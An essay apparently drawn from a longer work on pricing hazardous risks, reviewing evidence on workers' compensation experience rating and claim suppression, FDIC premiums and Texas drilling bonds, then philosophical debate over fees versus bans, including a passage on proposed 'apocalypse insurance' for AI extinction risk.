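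A larger study from Ontario has the same problem. In 2004 the province greatly increased the effect of past claims on premiums. *Financial incentives of experience rating in workers' compensation* (Tompa, Hogg-Johnson and colleagues, 2013) examined 21,558 firms from 1998 to 2007 and found that nearly every kind of claim fell after the change, including claims for permanent impairment. But claims had already been falling, and the change applied to every firm at once. The kinds of claim that showed an effect also varied by period, which made Tompa and colleagues suspect that some firms were managing their claims rather than reducing hazards.

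The two provinces also reward employers at different speeds. British Columbia adjusts the next premium gradually, while Ontario at that time sent rebates and surcharges at the end of each year. Tompa's team compared 6,600 organizations in British Columbia with 13,000 in Ontario over five years. The Institute for Work & Health's *Experience rating design differences lead to different outcomes in Ontario and B.C* (2016) reports that claims fell faster and further in Ontario, but the effect lasted longer in British Columbia. A quick rebate gets managers' attention, but it also rewards employers who can make their claims record look good for a single year.

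### Seventeen per cent in California

California does not experience-rate employers below a certain size, which provides something closer to a control group. The Workers' Compensation Insurance Rating Bureau of California (WCIRB), which calculates the ratings, compared 5,309 employers that had just crossed the size threshold with 2,644 that stayed just below it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Does Experience Rating Help Keep Workers Safe?*, report that claims fell 17% more among the newly rated employers in their first year. For claims involving time off work, the difference was 36%.

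Neither result is statistically significant. Small employers have few accidents, and 56% of the newly rated ones had no claims in the four years of the study, so a few more or fewer injuries could have produced the difference. WCIRB (2023) gave the 17% figure when it announced the study, without mentioning that it was not statistically significant.

In a second test with far more data, Zhang and colleagues compared 14,757 employers whose rating had gone from better than average to worse than average with about 226,000 others. Claims at the employers with worsened ratings fell 3% more in the first year and 8% more by the third, both significant differences. Construction firms improved most, with claims falling 15% more than their peers' by the third year, perhaps because a bad rating can stop them bidding for work.

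The main difficulty is that employers get a bad rating after an unusually bad year, and whatever they do, the next year is usually closer to normal. In this group, claims dropped from 200 per $100 million of payroll to 121 before the higher premium began. Zhang and colleagues sensibly left the bad year out of their comparison. But 121 was still well above the 86 recorded by other employers, so part of the later improvement may also have been a return to normal.

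In an earlier study for a California state commission, Neuhauser and colleagues used about 380,000 records to compare employers on either side of the threshold for experience rating. By the third year, experience rating had cut the cost of claims by 8% to 16%, depending on the method, and the fall in the number of claims was statistically significant. This is probably the best evidence that experience rating changes what small employers do.

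They also found that insurers rarely adjust premiums this way unless the law requires it. A $10,000 claim raised the premium of an experience-rated employer by about 16%, but the premium of an unrated one by only 0.5%. The insurers may have been right, since one accident is weak evidence of future risk at a small workplace. But the finding weakens Logue's argument that insurers can be left to find the right price, because a price that predicts losses well may respond too little to claims to change anyone's behavior.

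### Hiding injuries instead of preventing them

All these studies count claims, and an employer can reduce claims without preventing injuries. It can threaten workers who report accidents, offer a bonus for an accident-free month, or bring a worker with a broken wrist back to a desk job so that the claim shows no lost time. Claim suppression is any attempt by an employer to stop workers from reporting injuries or claiming benefits they are probably entitled to.

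The Institute for Work & Health (2021) estimated the rate of claim suppression in British Columbia at between 3.7% and 13%, and considered the lower end more likely. The estimate came from a survey of 699 people who said they had been hurt or made ill by their work in the previous three years. The higher figure includes anyone whose employer had asked them not to report lost time or had threatened them, even if they still filed a claim.

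Even the lower figure is large compared with the number of claims. Of the 404 people who had missed at least two days of work, 187 claimed. Another 26 did not claim because their employer pressured them or they thought they would get into trouble. If they had, there would have been 213 claims, so about 12% were suppressed. Campolieti and colleagues found that experience rating cut short-term disability claims by 8.5%. Suppression on the scale found in the survey could therefore account for the whole reduction.

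The survey doesn't prove that it did. The survey took place about thirty years later and deliberately included extra people from groups likely to face pressure. Some managers would also discourage claims under any system. Most of the people who didn't claim had other reasons, and the most common were not knowing their rights and thinking a claim wasn't worth the time.

Bonus schemes may make suppression worse. Among employers whose workers described it, 41% rewarded staff for having no accidents, compared with 6% of other employers. A few workers had stayed silent because their colleagues feared losing the bonus.

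One way to separate prevention from concealment is to look at the average cost of the claims that remain, as Neuhauser and colleagues did. Employers gain most by hiding small injuries, because expensive ones are hard to hide and employers want insurance to cover them. If an employer has 100 claims averaging $5,000 and hides eight that cost $500 each, the average for the other 92 rises to about $5,390. They found no rise in the average cost and concluded that employers had become safer.

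Two kinds of cheating could cancel out in this test. Firms raise the average when they hide minor injuries and lower it when they bring injured people back to work too soon. There is some evidence of the second. Tompa's earlier research on Ontario, summarized by the Institute for Work & Health in 2016, found that firms with more at stake had fewer lost-time claims but more claims without lost time. They also had more denied claims, and more claims that reopened after the employer was no longer responsible for the cost. In British Columbia, between 4% and 12% of claims filed as involving no lost time may have involved some.

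The same ambiguity affects California's 2023 results. By the third year, lost-time claims had fallen 11% more among employers with a worse rating, compared with 8% more for all claims. Zhang and colleagues took this as a sign that employers were preventing serious injuries in particular, but reclassifying those injuries would also produce this pattern.

Experience rating probably prevents some injuries, but fewer than the drop in claims suggests. Paul Petrie, a former vice-chair of British Columbia's appeal tribunal for injured workers, thinks the province should give it up. He wants employers to share the cost of injuries instead, according to The Safety Mag's *‘Moral crisis’*. *WorkSafeBC Failures Major Embarrassment Report* (MacLeod, 2025) quotes him as saying that enforcement against claim suppression is "virtually non-existent."

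Abolishing experience rating would remove a reason to hide injuries, but also a reason to prevent them. The Institute for Work & Health's *Manitoba takes measures to address claims suppression, review assessment rate model* describes a milder remedy that the province considered in 2014. A review recommended smaller adjustments for past claims and possibly some credit for good prevention programs. Credit for installing a machine guard is harder to abuse than credit for reporting few injuries, though an inspector has to check that the guard is there.

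### Two prices for the same deposit insurance

A bank's deposit insurance premium depends on things an examiner can check, mainly its capital and its supervisory rating. For eighteen months in the mid-1990s, American banks with identical records paid very different premiums, which gave researchers an unusually good test of whether higher premiums make banks safer.

In 1995, the FDIC ran one insurance fund mostly for commercial banks and another for savings institutions, although the two types of institution did much the same business by then. The law required the FDIC to cut a fund's premiums once the fund had enough money. The bank fund reached that point in May 1995, well before the savings fund, so its members paid lower premiums until Congress closed the gap at the end of 1996. Shoukry (2024), in *Insurance Pricing, Distortions, and Moral Hazard*, used this difference in timing to compare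 similar institutions in the two funds.

The new premiums were lower, but they rose much more sharply with risk. The table shows the 1996 rates in basis points, with institutions grouped by capital and by supervisors' opinion of them.

| Type of institution | Savings fund | Bank fund |
|---|---|---|
| Best rating, plenty of capital | 23 | 0 |
| Middle rating, plenty of capital | 26 | 3 |
| Worst rating, plenty of capital | 29 | 17 |
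| Worst rating, too little capital | 31 | 27 |

An institution with $1 billion of deposits that moved from the lowest premium rate to the highest would have paid an extra $800,000 a year if it belonged to the savings fund, or an extra $2.7 million if it belonged to the bank fund. Shoukry, an economist at the FDIC, found that institutions responded to the difference in rates. Risky institutions that would save more by improving were more likely to become safer, and safe ones that would pay more if they became riskier were more likely to stay safe.

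Lower premiums might explain part of this improvement, because a bank can add the money it saves to its capital and look safer without changing its lending. This explanation is more plausible for the safest banks, whose premiums fell by 23 basis points, than for the riskiest, whose premiums fell by only four. These were also good years for banks. Shoukry shows that banks moved in the right direction, but not that fewer of them failed in a crisis.

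Institutions in the savings fund faced high premiums that hardly depended on what they did. They responded by cutting deposits as a share of their liabilities by about 1.2 percentage points and borrowing instead from the Federal Home Loan Banks, because that money carried no premium. They also held less cash and made more loans, which earned more but left them less able to meet sudden withdrawals. Some institutions with deposits insured by both funds also appear to have used a loophole in the rules on selling deposits to move deposits into the fund with lower premiums.

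These tricks didn't save them much. The gap in premiums still cut savings institutions' profits, relative to those of similar banks, by about a fifth of their level before the gap opened. Shoukry also found that this loss was far larger than anything a bank could gain from extra risk, and concluded that fairly small differences in premiums might be enough to restrain banks. That may be too optimistic for a bank close to failure, whose owners have little left to lose. But the study is good evidence that ordinary banks respond to how steeply the premium rises with risk, and that a high charge that rises little with risk can push them toward risks it doesn't measure.

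### Texas makes every driller post a bond

In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring every oil and gas operator to post a bond or buy similar cover. Until then, a small company could drill, pollute and go bankrupt, leaving the state to deal with its wells. The rule took effect as each company renewed its yearly license between March 2002 and February 2003. Because the state had assigned the renewal months, *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019) could compare companies that already had to comply with others that didn't yet, at the same time and oil price.

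The share of operators that went out of business rose from 9% in the year before the rule to 15% in the year it took effect. Among the smallest fifth of companies, it rose from 17% to 28%, while among the largest fifth it stayed at 7%. These figures and the changes in the table come from Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”*. An orphan well is an unplugged well with no solvent owner, and a blowout is an uncontrolled release of oil or gas from a well.

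| Outcome | All companies | Smallest 80% of companies |
|---|---|---|
| Orphan wells left by companies that closed, per lease | 65% fall | 76% fall |
| Violations of water protection rules | 25% fall | 33% fall |
| Blowouts, per drilling rig | 69% fall | Not separated |
| Oil and gas output | Mostly moved to larger companies | About 5% fall |

In total, companies going out of business had been orphaning about 16 wells a month before the rule, and afterward they orphaned about three.

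The overall loss of output was modest because small operators sold their leases, and larger companies replaced most of the production they gave up. About 16% of the leases held by the smallest three-fifths of companies changed hands that year, compared with 9% in the years around it. Some expensive production stopped, but Boomhower suggests that the harm from this oil may have exceeded its value.

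Part of the improvement came from a change in which companies were drilling. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) notes that the companies with the worst environmental records left the market, and that insurers considered a driller's safety record when pricing its cover. A careful company could get cheap cover, while a reckless one might not get any. Changing which companies drill is different from making a given company more careful, but either would benefit people living near the wells.

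The evidence on blowouts is weaker than the evidence on orphan wells. Boomhower couldn't reliably match blowouts to companies, so the 69% comes from comparing the whole state before and after the law. The "after" period starts in June 2001, when the law passed, although nobody had to post a bond until the following March. Companies may have cleaned up early to get a better price on their bonds, or something else may have changed. Comparing Texas with neighboring Louisiana lowers the estimate to 51%, which is still large. The other Texas oil rules that changed in those two years were mostly procedural and don't seem capable of causing an effect that large.

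Despite the rule, Texas had a record backlog of more than 11,000 orphan wells by April 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Low-Producing Oil Wells Cause Headaches for Texans* (2026). The bonds were too small, covering less than 2% of the projected clean-up cost according to ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death*. They could drive out the weakest operators in 2002, but they fell far short of the clean-up cost for the remaining operators' wells.

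In *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman studied hundreds of thousands of wells in Texas and three other states from 1992 to 2023. In a typical year, 8% of the wells changed operators, and the least valuable ones tended to go to smaller companies. Five years after a sale, idle wells were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged than idle wells that had never been sold, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026).

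Some of these sales may simply reflect that a small company with low costs can keep an old well running longer. But a large company can also sell a well to avoid paying to plug it. The bonding rule moved wells to companies that could pay for plugging, and ordinary sales have since been moving the worst wells back to companies less able to pay.

### When the danger is a catastrophe

Experience rating works poorly for catastrophes because it depends on frequent events. In British Columbia, a firm with 100 workers could expect about 13 claims a year, enough to distinguish careful firms from careless ones fairly soon. The $10 billion plant would have no disaster in a three-year rating period 99.7% of the time, and a plant ten times as safe would have none 99.97% of the time. Both would almost always get the same discount, and the surcharge would be imposed only after a disaster had bankrupted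 the owner.

If an insurer rated the plant on leaks and small fires instead, the operator might hide them, as the evidence on suppression suggests. A near miss is much easier to hide than a broken leg because nobody needs a doctor, and engineers need honest reports of near misses to find out what might go wrong. Charging for each report could therefore make the plant look safer while making it more dangerous. Nuclear companies became more candid with INPO after it stopped circulating its reports to the rest of the industry.

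A fall in small accidents may also be weak evidence of a fall in large ones. In British Columbia, the charge reduced deaths by an estimated 13%, but the estimate was so uncertain that deaths could have halved or risen by half. Even a study of 4,293 firms over ten years couldn't show whether a charge that reduced minor claims had any effect on deaths. No such study is possible for disasters that happen once in 1,000 years.

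Bank premiums are a better model, because they charge for conditions that an inspector can see before anything goes wrong. Shoukry's results also suggest that, for safety, getting the discount for taking the precaution right matters more than getting the average rate right. A tax that is high but nearly flat, like the savings fund's premium, would not persuade the plant's owner to take the precaution.

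But without a record of past failures like the one for banks, regulators would have to rely on engineers to say which equipment deserves a discount and how much. Owners would also learn what the inspectors score. The savings institutions moved into loans when their premiums put them at a disadvantage. Similarly, a plant owner might pay for the approved equipment by cutting training or maintenance that earns no discount.

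The Texas rule is the most encouraging of the three for sudden accidents. Blowouts resemble catastrophes more than sprained backs do, and the state didn't need to estimate their odds. The bonds were also far smaller than the harm the companies could cause, which suggests that a bond can help even if it covers much less than the full loss, as long as whoever provides it turns away the worst applicants.

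Whether advance charges improve safety by removing risky firms depends on identifying those firms and having better owners to replace them. A bond company could look up a driller's violations, but it would learn little from a chemical plant's clean record. Texas had plenty of larger companies that were ready to take over a lease and could afford to plug a well. But few companies could pay for a $10 billion disaster, and none could pay for a much larger one, so a rule that removed every owner unable to pay for the larger disaster would leave no owners.

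The rule could still help with a plant like the one in the example by moving it from an owner with $500 million to one with $4 billion, enough to make the precaution worthwhile. The richer owner would then be tempted to sell the plant, just as a large oil company is tempted to sell an old well, so the requirement would have to apply to each new owner.

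## Does charging a fee make the risk acceptable?

Suppose a risk tax works as intended. The owner of the $10 billion plant installs the $2 million precaution, which cuts the yearly chance of a disaster to 1 in 2,000, and the state collects $5 million a year for the remaining danger. The neighbors still live with that danger without having been asked. Some philosophers think the payment does nothing to justify imposing the danger on them and may even make it worse.

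### Selling indulgences

Goodin (1994), in *Selling Environmental Indulgences*, compared pollution taxes to the indulgences of the medieval church, which took money from sinners and promised to shorten their punishment after death. The church was selling forgiveness that was God's to give. As *Market Based Solutions* summarizes the argument, governments likewise have no right to let people destroy something the government doesn't own. Goodin was writing about nature, but the plant's neighbors are a clearer case, because each life belongs to somebody who hasn't offered it for sale. By the same argument, a treasury that takes $5 million a year to let a company endanger them is charging for something it doesn't own.

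A fee may also change the moral meaning of imposing a risk. The philosopher Michael Sandel distinguishes fines, which express moral disapproval, from fees, which are only prices. If a company is charged a fee instead of a fine, it is buying something and has no wrongdoing to apologize for.

A fee also gives the rich an advantage. During the American Civil War, a man could pay to avoid military service. Heutel and Kelleher (2024), in *The Ethics of Pollution Pricing*, use this example to explain why some people think citizens should not be able to buy their way out of certain duties. If refraining from endangering others is one of those duties, a company shouldn't be able to escape it because it can afford to pay $5 million.

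The complaint is harder to dismiss when the fee is compared with the expected deaths. Suppose 10,000 people live near the plant, a disaster would kill 1,000 of them, and the $10 billion of harm is those deaths valued at $10 million each. With the precaution in place, the plant kills an average of one neighbor every two years, and its owner pays $10 million over that period. No legislature would let a company pay the same amount to shoot one neighbor every two years.

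### What the fee replaces

*The Morality of Market Mechanisms to Control Pollution* (Beckerman and Pasek, 2003) rejects three objections to pricing pollution: that pollution is inherently immoral, that money can't properly value the environment, and that selling permission to pollute unfairly favors the rich.

They seem right about the first point, that imposing a risk without consent is not always wrong. If it were, it would be wrong to drive a car or fly a plane over a house. Heutel and Kelleher cite the philosopher Matt Zwolinski, who says that strict libertarians, for whom any unwanted intrusion violates a person's rights, are "too sensitive by far" to pollution. The comparison with shooting is also incomplete, since a gunman chooses a victim and means to kill. But these arguments show only that some imposed risks are acceptable, not that paying $5 million makes this one acceptable.

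The second objection is stronger against a catastrophe than against ordinary pollution. Edward Page, who criticizes carbon markets on other grounds, argues that even if nobody can trade human lives against money, concluding the same about the environment takes several undefended steps. His argument may help to defend a carbon tax, but it doesn't help to defend a fee for the plant's risk, because the plant's victims would be people.

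A better reply is that a plant like this one is often legal already, and its owner pays through liability for only a twentieth of the expected harm. A tax would charge the owner for a risk they can now impose almost free, rather than sell them a new permission. The comparison with indulgences is much stronger when a government lifts a ban in return for money.

Goodin argues that economists who call a tax optimal imply that the remaining pollution is "actually right," while someone who uses a tax to reach a limit chosen on other grounds need only claim that it is permissible, given the other things a society needs. A legislature could decide that no plant may exceed a 1-in-2,000 chance of disaster and then use a tax to encourage owners to do better than that. The economist Jonathan Aldred doubts that governments can keep these two uses of a tax separate, because a price introduces a rival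 account of what something is worth. Officials who collect $5 million a year from a plant might wonder why an owner offering $10 million has to obey the limit, which is a reason to write the limit into law rather than leave it to the tax office.

Caney and Hepburn (2011) concluded in *Carbon Trading* that the only sound objections to carbon markets were about fair distribution, and that these objections called for reforming the markets rather than abolishing them. A risk tax raises the same worry about favoring the rich, though mostly because of who lives near the plant. If officials measure harm by lost earnings and property, a disaster in a poor town counts for less than one in a rich suburb with the same number of people. The tax would then be lower in the poor town, giving companies a reason to build there. Officials could largely prevent this by valuing every life equally.

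### When to set a price and when to punish

If some risks should be priced and others banned, officials need a way to decide which, and Cooter (1984) proposed one in *Prices and Sanctions*. A price is money owed for doing something the law permits, and a sanction is a penalty for doing something the law forbids.

Prices and sanctions affect behavior differently. A price rises gradually, so a company weighs each extra bit of danger against the added charge. A sanction imposes the full penalty on anyone who exceeds a limit. Most people therefore stay within the limit, so a somewhat larger penalty changes little, but moving the limit changes their behavior. Officials need to know where the limit belongs to use a sanction well, whereas to use a price well they need to measure the harm.

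Cooter's rule is therefore that officials should use a price when they can measure the harm but don't know how people ought to behave, and a sanction when they know how people ought to behave but can't measure the harm. *The Carrot and the Stick* (*Regulation* magazine, 1985), which summarizes the article, gives strict liability as an example of a price and negligence as an example of a sanction.

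The table applies the rule to the plant, which earns $30 million a year. The precaution halves whatever the chance of disaster is.

| What officials know | Yearly expected harm without the precaution | Right conduct | Better tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds are 1 in 1,000, but only the owner knows the precaution's cost | $10 million | Take the precaution if it costs less than $5 million | Price |
| Odds are between 1 in 200 and 1 in 2,000, and the precaution costs $2 million | $5 million to $50 million | Take the precaution and stay open | Sanction |
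| Odds are between 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000, and the precaution costs $2 million | $100,000 to $100 million | Anything from closing to running without the precaution | Neither is clearly better |

The second row shows why a safety order can be sensible even when nobody agrees on the odds. Officials who misjudge the odds by a factor of ten would set a badly wrong tax but still require the right equipment. Similarly, moving a reactor's backup generator out of a basement that might flood is the better choice across a wide range of flood estimates.

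The third row is closer to the catastrophes that worry people most, and Cooter's rule doesn't settle whether to ban the plant. One way to choose is to compare the two mistakes. If the odds are really 1 in 100, allowing the plant costs society $22 million a year even with the precaution ($30 million of earnings, less $2 million for the precaution and $50 million of expected harm). If the odds are 1 in 100,000, closing it wastes almost $30 million a year. These mistakes are about equally bad, so there is no strong case for a ban.

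If the worst accident would cost $1 trillion instead of $10 billion, wrongly leaving the plant open could cost about $5 billion a year, while wrongly closing it would still cost at most $30 million. A ban, at least until somebody narrows the range, makes much more sense for an activity whose possible loss far exceeds its benefits than for one whose benefits might be just as large.

Sanctions, unlike prices, usually depend on a person's state of mind. An owner who hides a near miss from inspectors has done something wrong however likely a disaster was, so the state should punish the owner rather than charge a higher tax. A company can owe both a price for the danger that remains after it has taken every required precaution and a penalty for lying about that danger.

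### What the neighbors would have agreed to

A government can charge for a risk or ban it without asking the neighbors who are exposed to it. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) imagined a person's rights as a line around them and asked whether others may cross it if they pay compensation, or whether the law should forbid crossing it without consent.

Nozick defined full compensation as just enough to leave a person no worse off. He thought this was often unfair, because the person who infringes the other's rights keeps all the gain. Market compensation, his term for the amount the two sides would have agreed on beforehand, is usually higher.

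With the precaution in place, the plant imposes $5 million of expected harm a year on 10,000 neighbors, or $500 each. Paying them that amount would be roughly full compensation if they are indifferent to risk. But the plant also produces a surplus of $23 million a year, and neighbors who could refuse would want a share. If they bargained for half, each would receive another $1,150, for a total of $1,650. So a tax equal to expected harm gives the owner the right incentive but charges less than a third of what the neighbors might have demanded.

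Nozick's other reason for forbidding some acts was fear. If a man announces that he may break your arm next month and will pay you $2,000 if he does, you will spend the month afraid, even though you may think a stranger lucky when you hear that he broke his arm and collected $2,000. People who never get hurt also feel this fear, and nobody pays them for it. You wouldn't feel it if you knew that someone might borrow your car and compensate you fully. Nozick concluded that the law may forbid acts that people would fear even if they knew they would receive full compensation.

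Nozick's argument from fear explains why paying the victims after an explosion isn't enough. If one plant in 100 explodes, people near the other 99 may have been afraid too. But fear is a poor guide to danger. A nuclear plant would fail Nozick's test because people fear it, while a carcinogen nobody had noticed would pass, even if it killed more people. Nozick wondered whether people who grew up with a risk might get used to it, in which case fear wouldn't be a very deep reason for a ban.

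Nozick didn't want to forbid every boundary crossing without consent, because that would punish people for accidents and because getting consent beforehand can be impossible or very expensive. If a plant worth $23 million a year needed the consent of 10,000 neighbors, any one of them could block it. For such cases, he was willing to consider allowing the act and requiring compensation afterward, provided the act didn't cause the kind of fear he described. But he also asked how people could know that they could afford the compensation. The plant's owner knows that the compensation would be unaffordable, so the remaining options are insurance, money committed in advance, or a ban.

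Banning a risky activity might also require compensation. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) explains that, in Nozick's defense of the state, a dominant protection agency could stop people from enforcing their own rights because of the danger to others, but had to compensate them. Applying this to the plant would mean paying a company to stop endangering its neighbors, which seems backward. Warren's *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State* (2026) argues that Nozick's defense fails at every step. The points about fear and fair prices don't depend on that defense.

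### Who should receive the money

A risk tax goes to the treasury, so the neighbors who bear the danger may get no more from it than anyone else. This matters a lot to whether the fee makes the risk morally acceptable, though it doesn't change the owner's incentives.

Barry and Cullity, in *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?*, describe a man whose motorboat poisons one river while he runs a machine that cleans another. He has endangered the people downstream on the first river, and the good he does on the second doesn't obviously justify that. A government that taxes the plant and builds a school 300 miles away is in a similar position. Barry and Cullity add that a complaint about recklessness doesn't depend on whether any harm follows. So the neighbors can object today, even if the plant never explodes and even if philosophers are right that risk is not in itself a harm.

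Giving the neighbors the money is the obvious answer, but it could remove their reason to press for the precaution. A $10 million tax would pay each of them $1,000 a year without the precaution and $500 with it. If the payments exactly compensated them for the danger, they would be no better off with the precaution. The payments might also attract new residents, increasing the number of people a disaster could kill.

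The example of Barry and Cullity's other boater suggests a better use of the money. She runs her cleaning machine in the same river she pollutes, so the people downstream are in no more danger than if she had stayed at home. The state could similarly spend the tax on warning sirens, shelters and a hospital burns unit near the plant. This wouldn't remove all the danger, but it would help the people exposed to it without paying anyone to move closer. Philosophers have paid little attention to how governments use the revenue from pollution charges, and Heutel and Kelleher report that none of the ethical studies they cite considers it.

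### Paying people before everyone dies

Deciding who gets paid, and when, is hardest if the disaster could kill everyone. Levine (2025) points out in *AI Insurance Is Expensive* that if AI wiped out humanity, nobody would be left to sue, so an ordinary insurer could sell cover against that outcome very cheaply.

In *Apocalypse insurance, and the hardline libertarian take on AI risk* (2023), an AI safety researcher who writes under the name So8res argues that an AI company that might kill everyone should pay each person now for risking their life. Otherwise the company keeps the gains if the gamble succeeds and everybody else bears the loss if it fails, which So8res considers a form of theft. The company would need to pay enough that people would rather take the money and bear the risk than have neither. A company that couldn't afford this would have to stop.

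Readers replying to *Apocalypse insurance* tried to work out the price. One used a forecast by people with good records in prediction contests, who put the chance of an AI apocalypse before 2100 at 0.38%. The reader valued the world at 20 years of its economic output, spread the cost over 77 years, and arrived at about $100 billion a year.

Divided among 8 billion people, that is only about $12 each a year. The reader acknowledged that the figure leaves out the value of people's lives. At $10 million a life, the value used for the plant's neighbors, the companies would owe each person about $490 a year, or nearly $4 trillion in total. Both prices also depend on the 0.38% probability, and other readers objected that nobody has an objective probability to use.

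Even if people agreed on the probability, there might be no price that everyone would accept. One reader would take a 16% chance of death for $1 million today, but not for any sum if he already had $50 million. So a company that needed everyone's consent could never get it. Other readers worried about giving officials the power to charge people for harm that hadn't happened. One pointed out that some libertarians, such as Murray Rothbard, would allow action only against immediate and direct threats, but saw this as a problem with Rothbard's theory rather than a reason not to worry about AI.

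So8res had suggested letting companies pay partly with a share of what their AI would earn. A reader objected that a company planning to keep 10% of an immensely rich future could promise to keep only 9%, and the 1% it gave up would be worth far more than any premium. Nobody would have received any money, and the danger would be the same as before.

So8res agreed that the scheme was underspecified and said it was meant to make a point of principle. It is more persuasive as a principle than as a policy. It explains why insurance that pays out after the disaster is worthless here, and why money paid to a government that would perish with everyone else is a poor substitute for consent. But if no one can calculate or afford the necessary payment, the argument leads to a ban. So8res accepts this and calls for states to enforce a worldwide halt to AI development until people understand the technology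 better. Someone who thinks the risk is tiny, or the benefits enormous, will reject that conclusion, and the idea of advance payment can't settle the disagreement.

### When paying replaces guilt

The moral question of whether a fee excuses a wrong is separate from the factual question of whether it makes people behave worse. A fee could be morally acceptable and still lead to worse behavior.

The best-known evidence comes from ten private daycare centers in Haifa, Israel. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, counted how many parents picked up their children late each week. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centers began charging parents 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for arriving ten or more minutes late. These centers removed the fine at the start of week 17. The table shows the average number of late pick-ups per center each week.

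| Centers | Weeks 1–4, before the fine | Weeks 5–16, during the fine | Weeks 17–20, after the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six that introduced the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four that did not | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Late pick-ups rose from about 5% to about 10% under the fine and stayed high after it ended. The parents may have felt that paying made it acceptable to keep a teacher waiting, although the money went to the owner and the teacher got none of it. Gneezy and Rustichini also suggest an explanation that doesn't involve guilt. The contract hadn't mentioned lateness, so parents might have feared that coming late too often would lead to something serious, such as losing their place. Once there was a fine, they would have concluded that the worst that could happen was a $2.70 charge.

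Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2020), in *Is a fine still a price?*, asked people about a similar situation in an online survey and got the opposite result. Respondents said they would be late less often if there were a fine and would return to their old habits when it ended. A second survey, about reporting income for tax, gave similar answers, and neither survey found much evidence that fines displace social motives. Survey answers are weaker evidence than parents' actual behavior in Haifa, but the Haifa result comes from only six fined centers in one city.

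Offering payment can also make people less willing to accept a risk. In research published in 1997, the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked Swiss residents whether they would accept a nuclear waste site nearby. Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013) reports that 50.8% of 305 residents said yes without payment, but only 24.6% did when offered money, and that acceptance fell from 41.0% to 27.4% in another survey of 206 residents. The size of the payment made no difference, so many people seem to have objected to the offer itself rather than to the amount.

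This finding suggests that some people will accept a danger as a duty to their country but not as a paid service, which is a difficulty for anyone who hopes to win the neighbors' consent with cash. People might feel differently about a private chemical plant, which nobody has a civic duty to host. The finding doesn't show that companies become careless when they have to pay.

The daycare study doesn't show much about companies either. The fine was less than a babysitter's hourly wage, and Gneezy and Rustichini expected that a very large one would stop lateness. The plant's owner would save $5 million in tax by spending $2 million on the precaution, which is a much stronger reason to behave well than a $2.70 fine. A chemical company also has lawyers who know what the law allows, so a new charge is less likely to mislead it about the worst that can happen. In studies of charges on firms, such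 as bank premiums and oil-well bonds, the firms mostly responded in the expected direction.

Small charges on people don't always backfire. Heutel and Kelleher describe an experiment by Juan-Camilo Cardenas in which a small fine made people less selfish, though an earlier experiment of his had found the opposite. They add that a ban can weaken good motives too. A driver who has to buy an electric car may do less for the environment in other ways, and a plant manager who has installed everything on the official list may stop looking for other dangers.

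Still, some precautions happen only because an engineer insists on them. Suppose the plant's engineers would have persuaded the owner to take the $2 million precaution, even though it saved only $250,000 a year in liability. A flat $10 million tax would let the owner reply that the company already pays for that risk. A tax that fell by $5 million if the owner took the precaution would give the engineers a financial argument for it. The state could also help them by punishing managers who ignore or conceal a known danger, whether or not the company has paid its tax.
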